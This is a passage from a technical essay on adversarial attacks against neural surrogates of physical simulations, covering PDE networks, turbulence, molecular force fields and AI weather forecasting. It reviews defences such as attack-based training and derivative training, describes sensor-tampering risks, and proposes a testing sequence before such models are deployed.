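because the true solution F(a) satisfies the equation exactly. So the residual is the model's error with A applied to it, and if the residual hardly changes when the input changes, the error can't change much either. StablePDENet attacks the network by searching for inputs with a large residual. It trains on those inputs and adds a penalty on

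‖r(a + d) − r(a)‖² / ‖d‖²

This penalises the sensitivity mismatch but not a correct response to the input, and it needs no solver runs. In most of the experiments, Huang and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps and, after the first 5,000, made a new batch of attacked inputs every 1,000 steps, for a total of only 45 batches.

They compared three versions of a physics-informed network on one-dimensional problems. The table gives relative errors in percent before and after a perturbation at the larger of two budgets. The errors after the perturbation are measured against a recomputed true answer.

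| Equation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.2 → 106 | 2.0 → 9.6 | 2.3 → 4.3 |
| Poisson | 6.6 → 1,560 | 2.6 → 7.9 | 1.5 → 4.5 |
| Burgers | 6.4 → 89 | 7.3 → 28 | 7.2 → 16 |
| Helmholtz, near resonance | 17.7 → 18.7 | 4.3 → 4.5 | 2.7 → 3.0 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement, and the penalty roughly halves the remaining error in the first three rows. On the heat equation, this also nearly doubled the error on ordinary inputs. The true gains may be smaller, because the researchers designed the perturbations against the ordinary network, not the other two.

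The ordinary network was also a weak baseline. On the Poisson equation, its error grew by 9.6 per unit of perturbation and its residual by 12.7. If the ends of the loaded string had stayed fixed, as they should, a residual of 12.7 could have caused an error of at most about 12.7/π², or 1.3. So most of the error must have come from movement at the ends. A designer can prevent this by multiplying the network's output by x(1 − x), which is zero at both ends.

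Even with the penalty, the network's response was wrong on two of the equations. For heat, the mismatch was 0.37 per unit of perturbation, whereas a network that ignored the perturbation would have had a mismatch of 0.11, the size of the true response. The ratio was similar for Poisson, but on the other two equations the mismatch was smaller than the true response.

Sun also points out that a small residual doesn't guarantee that an output is close to the solver's, and that many neural operators return only the final state, which isn't enough to compute the time derivatives in the equation. In the Darcy test, training on residual attacks left 41% of the original vulnerability, compared with 18% for solver-integrated training.

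### Letting attacks choose the next simulation

Attacks can also help developers choose which simulations to run, an approach called active learning. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* combines this approach with a network layer that filters the input. The paper presents the combination as a defence for surrogates like the heat-exchanger networks, but tests it only on Burgers' equation with 64 grid points.

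Training starts with 50 simulations. In each round, differential evolution searches for damaging inputs, the solver computes the correct answers for 20 new inputs, and the network trains again. Between 30% and 70% of the new inputs are meant to be ordinary smooth ones, and the share rises if accuracy on ordinary inputs gets worse. The filter compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers, expands them again and blends the result with the original input. Every strategy in the table used 600 simulations.

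| Training inputs | Filter | Ordinary error (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No | 3.27 | 12.15 |
| Smooth and random bumps | No | 3.97 | 4.53 |
| Smooth | Yes | 2.59 | 2.64 |
| Chosen by attacks | No | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| Chosen by attacks | Yes | 1.21 | 0.83 |

Choosing training inputs by attack worked better on both measures than adding random bumps. But each attack adds a single bump of fixed width, so it can vary only the bump's position and height. Training on such bumps can cover nearly everything the test attack can do, so the results are weak evidence about other perturbations.

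In the last row, the error under attack is lower than the ordinary error, which indicates a problem with the test. The attack can use a bump of zero height, which leaves the input unchanged, so the worst-case error can't be lower than the error on the original input. Either the two figures come from different inputs or the search missed the worst case. Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be chance.

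### Labelling the states where a surrogate goes wrong

Dai and colleagues applied a similar idea to three-dimensional turbulence, where solver runs take much more computation. The states that a real flow visits form its attractor, and training simulations contain no others. The researchers' method, off-attractor supervision, adds 242 states from outside the attractor to the training data:

- **States the surrogate reached by itself (132).** These came from running it on its own predictions for 4 to 32 steps.
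- **States found by attacks (66).** The attacks made the surrogate freeze, amplify small changes or break physical rules.
- **Perturbed training states (44).** The perturbations followed directions that the real flow either amplifies or strongly damps.

Only the last group used the solver to choose its states. The solver then ran once for every state to compute the next four frames, which served as the correct answer. The attacks needed only the network's gradient, so the solver didn't need an adjoint.

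The surrogate ran for a median of 721 steps, up from 21, before its energy left a wide normal range or its flow froze. Surrogates trained with five different random seeds lasted between 705 and 784 steps. Adding random noise to the inputs, a common remedy, raised the median to only 29 steps, and training on several of the surrogate's own steps in a row raised it to 89. Both remedies still train the surrogate to predict the original flow's future. That target is nearly right for fine-grained noise, because a real flow removes most of it in one step. But when the error resembles the surrogate's own, the target is wrong by about as much as the error itself.

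More data alone did not produce the improvement. A surrogate trained on 984 new frames of ordinary simulation, slightly more than the 968 required for the 242 states, lasted 47 steps. The method's surrogate lasted 54 steps when trained without the states it had reached by itself, and 396 when trained without the attacks.

Models trained only on attack states ran for 76 steps before failing when the attacks used only the network, and for 45 when the attacks included the solver and maximised the one-step error. Sun found attacks that included the solver more useful for training on simpler flows, but measured error under attack instead of time to failure.

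The surrogate's stability improved far more than its accuracy. Within about one turnover time, or 20 steps, its error exceeded the size of the flow, so predicting zero everywhere would have been more accurate. Chaos alone can't explain this, since the correlation between two solver runs that started 5% apart took six turnover times to fall to 0.5. The surrogate's measure of fluid rotation fell from 932 times too high to 7.4 times too high. The surrogate's error after a single step was 1.7 times that of the original network.

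The largest growth of a small perturbation in one step fell from a factor of 2.86 to 1.01, close to the solver's 1.04, but the surrogate still barely damped fine-grained noise. A Fourier neural operator trained the same way improved only from 17 steps to 35 and still froze. All these tests used fairly weak turbulence in a simple box.

### Training on derivatives

A more direct way to reduce the sensitivity mismatch is to give the network the correct sensitivities. The training loss becomes

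‖f(x) − F(x)‖² + λ ‖(J_f − J_F)ᵀ v‖²

where J_f and J_F are the Jacobians of the model and the true system, v is a vector of random numbers and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the second term averages out to the sum of the squares of every entry in J_f − J_F. The network therefore learns the whole Jacobian without anyone having to compute it in full. One adjoint run supplies J_Fᵀv, which for a field of 256 by 256 points contains 65,536 numbers.

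Evidence for this method includes the simulated-flow test mentioned at the start, in which errors built up more slowly in a neural operator trained with constrained derivatives. The convection study would suit a further test, because its researchers already had an adjoint but trained all four surrogates only on forecasts.

Derivatives are most useful for short forecasts. At the rate Dai and colleagues measured for turbulence, small differences would grow about 6,000-fold in ten turnover times if nothing limited them. A derivative that large describes the effect of only extremely small perturbations.

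Penalising the model's own Jacobian doesn't require an adjoint, but it also weakens correct responses. If a linear model's true weight is w and training minimises (ŵ − w)² + λŵ², the learned weight ŵ is w/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, the model's response is 20% too weak. Gloeckler and colleagues found a similar effect, in which their penalty made probability distributions too broad.

Dai and colleagues describe other, less blunt constraints, which limit how much parts of the network can amplify their input or penalise Jacobians that let small changes build up over successive steps. Their own surrogate reached a low growth rate without any such penalty, and nobody has shown whether combining the two approaches would help.

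### Molecular force fields

Training on derivatives is already common in chemistry. A force field gives the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, and the forces are the negative derivatives of the energy. A quantum-mechanical calculation for methane can supply one energy and 15 force components, and developers often train on both.

Instead of attacking accuracy directly, Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, looked for structures on which several networks disagreed. They trained five networks on different parts of the data and moved the atoms to maximise

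e^(−E/kT) · σ²

where σ² is the variance of the five force predictions, E is the average predicted energy, and kT sets how much energy the search allows. The first factor steers the search away from structures that a real molecule would almost never take. They then ran quantum calculations for the structures they found, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

For ammonia, the initial networks produced no stable simulations. After two rounds of attacks, 83% of simulations were stable, compared with 63% for networks trained on randomly displaced atoms. The journal version of *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* added a test on zeolites, porous minerals that can hold other molecules. When 543 attacked structures were added to the training data, 3% of simulations were unstable, compared with 8% when 4,879 frames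 from ordinary simulations were added.

Disagreement between networks is an imperfect guide to error, because they can all agree on a wrong answer. They also tend to disagree by less than their actual error. Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, corrected for this with a formula

estimated error = a · σᵇ

and chose a and b to fit structures with known errors. Their search then aimed for a moderate error instead of the largest possible one. Structures found with the corrected estimate had errors close to the target, while those found without it had errors about twice as large. The correction became unreliable for large errors, which were rare in the data used to fit it.

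Cezar and colleagues started from a single structure of liquid water and trained one type of network to run stably with about 80 structures. DeePMD, the type of network attacked in the five-field study, needed 220 to 350. An earlier study had used 10,000 structures, but its simulations still failed after about a quarter of a nanosecond on average, while Cezar and colleagues' ran for the full two nanoseconds. For water inside a porous metal-organic material, about 250 structures were enough.

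These savings could let chemists use more accurate quantum methods that are too slow for thousands of calculations. But the comparisons are with studies of different systems, so they don't show how much of the saving came from the adversarial search. The ammonia and zeolite tests are better evidence of that.

### Costs and guarantees for larger models

Whether a method is practical depends largely on how many solver runs it needs. A simulation of the heat exchanger takes 45 to 90 minutes, so active learning with 600 simulations would take 450 to 900 hours on the same computer. In solver-integrated training, attacking just 20 inputs for 50 steps each would require 1,000 solver runs, or 750 to 1,500 hours, before counting the gradients. Running the solver only once per input, after the attack is finished, would take 15 to 30 hours.

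Excessive smoothing is harder to measure. In the seismic deconvolution test, a network trained on adversarial examples lost more detail than one trained with random noise. A filter that removes suspicious bumps could also remove real ones. Huang and colleagues report that StablePDENet handled a sudden jump in temperature better than the other networks, although its training data contained no jumps. But heat flow blurs a jump anyway, so a network that smooths too much could still do well. An equation that preserves sharp features would be a harder test.

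None of these methods gives a proved limit on the error of a full-size scientific model. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a linear equation, the error can grow no faster than ‖A⁻¹‖ times the fastest growth of the residual. But training measures that growth only for some inputs and directions, and Huang and colleagues say they offer no global guarantee.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* suggests adding methods with proven guarantees, such as limiting how much a network can amplify any change in its input. That would limit the change in the prediction, but the true answer can change too. If each can change by at most L times the size of the perturbation, the error can still grow by as much as 2L times that size.

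*Flexible uncertainty calibration for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2026) adapts the error estimate to each atom's surroundings. It draws on conformal prediction, a method whose error ranges contain the true answer with a guaranteed frequency. That guarantee normally applies to new data that resemble the calibration data, so it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

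None of the studies described here used attack-based training on a global weather model. Dai and colleagues report that some of the methods that constrain the network itself have been demonstrated on global weather fields, but the aim was to keep long forecasts stable.

Attack-based training of a weather model would need correct answers for altered states, and records such as ERA5 contain only the weather that actually happened. A physics-based model M could supply the answers, but the network would then also learn that model's biases. One way to reduce this problem is to use only the physics-based model's response to the change:

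new answer = y + M(x + d) − M(x)

where y is the recorded weather that followed the state x. Any bias that is the same in both runs cancels. Each example would require a run from the altered state and one from the original, and the forecasts would have to be short enough that chaos doesn't dominate the difference.

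## What should be checked before such a model is deployed?

Before relying on a learned model, its users should work out which bad inputs could realistically reach it, search for the worst of them, check a sample of the model's results against a trusted solver, and decide what to use if the model fails. No weather service, regulator or technical standard appears to require all four steps.

A model needs testing even if nobody wants to sabotage it, because harmful inputs can arise without an attacker. Random noise rarely does the worst harm, but a measurement error may follow a harmful pattern, or a design program may find inputs for which the model's predictions are too favourable. A forecasting or control program may also rely on the model's derivatives where they are wrong. If someone might tamper with the data, the model needs testing against that too.

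### Tampering with sensors

The suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport is an example of a simple attempt to manipulate a sensor reading. On 15 April 2026, the temperature there had peaked at 18.8 °C and fallen to 16.9 °C when the reading jumped to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. This jump and a similar one on 6 April affected contracts on which people had bet about $1.4 million, according to Insurance Journal. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake and that no other weather station in the area recorded the jump. The French weather service told DL News that its complaint rested partly on "physical findings" about one of its instruments. The investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to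 a Weather App Near You* (2026).

If someone did tamper with the sensor, the case shows that a person with a motive can reach an official instrument, but not that anyone can produce the coordinated pattern of changes that the GenCast attack needed. A five-degree jump at one station is easy to spot. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance at the airport, was among those who reported it.

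The financial motive to tamper with weather data is growing. Trading in weather and climate contracts on Kalshi, a prediction market, is on track to reach $1.1 billion a year. Kalshi now settles these contracts with readings that The Weather Company has compared with nearby stations and with a weather model. These comparisons should catch a spike at a single station, but small changes at many stations are harder to detect.

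Suppose 100 stations each have an independent error of about 1 °C, and a check rejects any reading that is off by more than 3 °C. An attacker who raises every reading by 0.3 °C will rarely trigger this check. The average of the 100 readings has an error of only about 0.1 °C, so a check on the average would probably reveal the shift. But if the attacker raises half the readings and lowers the other half, the average stays the same, and the defender has to look for that pattern.

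Satellites supply most of the data, and no single country controls them. Among the weather satellites that contribute to global data assimilation, Imgrund and colleagues count 49 run by US agencies, 14 by European agencies and 3 by Chinese agencies. They think an attack like theirs is beyond ordinary criminals but within reach of a state, which could falsify data from its own satellites. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) discusses data corruption as a military strategy with implications for civilian data.

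In a factory or power station, an attacker would more likely alter readings between the sensors and the model. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* assumes this access to the heat exchanger's data without demonstrating it. With that access and a copy of the model to query, finding each attack took about two minutes on a graphics processor.

### Errors that follow a pattern

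Ordinary faults can resemble the errors a model is most vulnerable to, because real measurement errors are often correlated. For example, thermometers at weather stations can read too high in direct sun. Carrier Management (2026) reports that WindBorne, an AI forecasting company, noticed this while trading on prediction markets and changed how it prepares its training data. In the tsunami study, slow drift in the readings did far more harm than independent noise of the same size.

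Tests of a weather model should remove whole groups of readings as well as add noise, because readings can go missing together. In April 2026, five tornadoes struck near Kansas City after an official forecast that afternoon had given no chance of any. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that several balloon launches in the region had been missed or delayed that morning, which may have contributed to the forecast error.

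The clearest example in an operational AI model comes from ECMWF, which upgraded its data assimilation in May 2026. The upgrade made the initial conditions more accurate, but ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, produced significantly worse forecasts from them until it was trained further on the new data (ECMWF, 2026). AIFS had probably learned to compensate for the particular errors in the old initial conditions. A test with random noise would probably not have revealed this, because the harm came from a consistent difference between the old and new data.

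### When an optimiser exploits the surrogate

Engineers often use a surrogate to search for a better design. A program proposes a design, the surrogate predicts its performance, and the program changes the design to improve the prediction. The program repeats this thousands of times and returns the design with the best prediction. Designs also get good predictions in any region where the surrogate overestimates performance, so the search tends to end there.

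This happens even if the surrogate's errors are random. Suppose the true performance of the candidate designs has a standard deviation of s, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of e. If both follow bell curves and are independent, then for the design with the best predicted score, on average,

false share of the predicted gain = e² / (s² + e²)

Early in a project, the designs might differ by 10% and the surrogate might be accurate to 1%. Only about 1% of the predicted gain is then false. Later, the remaining designs might differ by just 0.5%. If the surrogate is still accurate to 1%, its errors are larger than the differences between designs, and 80% of the predicted gain is false.

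An optimiser can do worse if the errors follow a pattern. For example, if the model is 5x₁ − 4x₂ but the true answer is x₁, an optimiser that can change each input by up to 0.1 to minimise the output will lower x₁ and raise x₂ by 0.1 each. The predicted improvement is 0.9, but the true improvement is only 0.1.

The heat-exchanger study shows how efficiently a search can find such regions. Roy and colleagues attacked their surrogates with differential evolution, which is also a common design tool. With three inputs free to change, the search succeeded against S-DeepONet in 94.5% of cases, often through the network's probably spurious response to heat flux at the end of the wall. An engineer who used the same search to find the heat-flux profile with the lowest pressure could end up with a profile that exploits the same response.

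The remedy is to run the solver on the proposed design and calculate

ratio = true improvement / predicted improvement

In the example with two inputs, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the ratio is close to 1, the program can search further away. If it is low, the engineer restricts the search to designs near the last one the solver confirmed and adds the new result to the training data. This trust-region method needs only one new solver run per round, but for the heat exchanger that run takes 45 to 90 minutes, so an engineer in a hurry may be tempted to skip it.

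### Using the gradient to correct or control

Data assimilation can use an AI model's gradient to work out which change to the initial condition would explain a new observation. For a single input, the correction is

B · h · m / (h² · B + R)

where B is the background's error variance, R is the observation's error variance, h is the model's sensitivity to the input, and m is the gap between the observation and the forecast. In one comparison with a conventional model, GraphCast was about ten times too sensitive to moisture. With a very precise observation, an h ten times too large makes the correction about a tenth of what it should be. With a very imprecise one, it makes the correction almost ten times too large.

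An optimised starting state can also depend on the model used to find it. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradient to adjust starting states, and the adjusted states improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts much less than GraphCast's.

A controller that adjusts pumps or valves may use the model's gradient to recalculate their settings every few seconds. If the gradient is wrong in the same way each time, the controller can keep pushing the plant in the wrong direction, so tests should cover the whole control loop and not just single predictions.

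### What weather services use in late 2026

ECMWF runs AI and physics-based forecasts side by side. It put its first single-forecast version of AIFS into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026, the same day as an upgrade to the physics-based system. ECMWF had provisionally planned version 3 for the last quarter of that year. The European flood-forecasting service also uses AIFS alongside physics-based forecasts. In the United States, NOAA introduced its own global AI models in December 2025 and kept its physics-based ones.

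AIFS still depends on ECMWF's physics-based system, which provides the initial condition for the AI ensemble. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) states that the aim is to combine the two approaches, not to replace physics-based modelling. ECMWF also describes independent machine-learning systems as "not yet operationally proven", though it is researching one that would forecast directly from observations.

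ECMWF stopped running in real time the AI models developed elsewhere when AIFS version 2 went live (ECMWF, 2026). The published attacks therefore don't directly test AIFS, the AI system it now uses, and there appears to be no published attack that does.

ECMWF publishes detailed comparisons of forecast accuracy, including tests of AIFS with the old and new initial conditions, but no adversarial test results seem to be public. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning defines terms and describes defences but doesn't require any tests. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act classes safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk, but it doesn't list weather forecasting.

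### A test sequence

The heat exchanger gives a sense of how much work a thorough test would take. The steps are the same for other models:

1. Define the input errors that could occur and the output error that would matter. The input errors should include drift, missing sensors, falsified readings and, for a weather model, the differences between two versions of the initial condition. The failure threshold should come from the decision at stake, because it can determine the result. When Roy and colleagues changed one input, attacks succeeded in 87% to 100% of cases with a threshold of 10%, in 9% to 25% with a threshold of 30%, and never with a threshold of 40%.
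2. Apply random errors with realistic sizes and patterns. If none of 50 independent tests fails, the true failure rate under such errors is probably below about 6%. This reveals nothing about the worst case.
3. Search for the most damaging errors within the same limits, both with and without the gradient. At two minutes per search, attacking all 310 of the heat exchanger's test inputs once would take about ten hours.
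4. Run the solver on a sample of the perturbed inputs. Checking all 310 would take about 230 to 465 hours, while checking 40 would take 30 to 60. Half of the sample should be the cases with the largest predicted changes, to find severe errors. The other half should be random, to estimate how common errors are.
5. Compare the model's sensitivities with the solver's. If the solver has an adjoint, this takes one adjoint run per output quantity. Otherwise, the tester can use finite differences, which means running the solver with a small change in some direction, then with the opposite change, and dividing the difference between the outputs by the total change. Covering all 102 inputs would take 204 runs, but ten important directions need only 20, or 15 to 30 hours. Repeating a few with half the change shows whether it was small enough.
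6. Choose a fallback and a rule for switching to it, then practise the switch. The fallback could be a solver, an older model or a human decision based on the raw readings.

The tests need repeating whenever the model or its data source changes, as the AIFS upgrade shows. This includes when the model is trained further on cases it failed.

### Checking only the alarming forecasts

One possible safeguard is to run a physics-based model whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this would miss an attack that hides a storm, because a calm forecast wouldn't trigger the check. Random checks of calm forecasts help only a little. If a service checks 5% of them and an attacker hides a storm in eight forecasts in a row, the service has only a 34% chance of checking at least one of the eight.

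A service that always runs both models avoids this problem, but false data could still mislead both if they start from the same initial condition, as the AI and physics-based forecasts do at ECMWF. The perturbations designed for FuXi, for example, also moved a typhoon in a physics-based model. Agreement between the two models is therefore evidence against a fault in the AI model, but not against false data. To check the data, a service could leave some readings from a trusted source out of the initial condition, then compare them with it.

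Imgrund and colleagues also object that a disagreement doesn't prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict extreme weather earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones. Even without proof, forecasters can treat the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, look at the readings behind it and warn people that a storm is possible. This will cause more false alarms, so the service has to decide in advance how large a disagreement must be before forecasters respond.

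### Should deployment wait?

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust the data. No weather model has a proven guarantee of robustness, many organisations supply the observations, and an attack that hides a hurricane from the forecast could lead to deaths.

Delay would also do harm, because better forecasts help people prepare for real storms. ECMWF's AI ensemble beats leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and ECMWF compares the improvement from AIFS to about ten years of ordinary research and development. Nobody appears to have documented an attack that steered an operational AI forecast, but this is weak evidence of safety, since a successful attack could look like an ordinary mistake. Months after the Kansas tornadoes, it was still unclear why the forecast had failed, though nobody had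 suggested tampering.

If a weather service keeps its physics-based forecasts running, the case for adding AI forecasts is stronger than the case for delaying them. Requiring fully trusted data is unrealistic, and physics-based models use the same observations. Data that isn't fully trusted would justify delaying the AI models alone only if they were known to be easier to mislead, and researchers haven't yet tested both kinds of model against the perturbations that would most distort each one's forecasts.

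The case for delay is much stronger where a learned model would be the only source of a safety-critical prediction. Roy and colleagues cite US plans for AI in nuclear infrastructure with deployment timelines as short as 30 months. A reactor operator can't wait for a full simulation to confirm a surrogate's answer. Until a surrogate has passed tests like these, the operator needs alarms and shutdown limits that use instrument readings instead of the surrogate's output.
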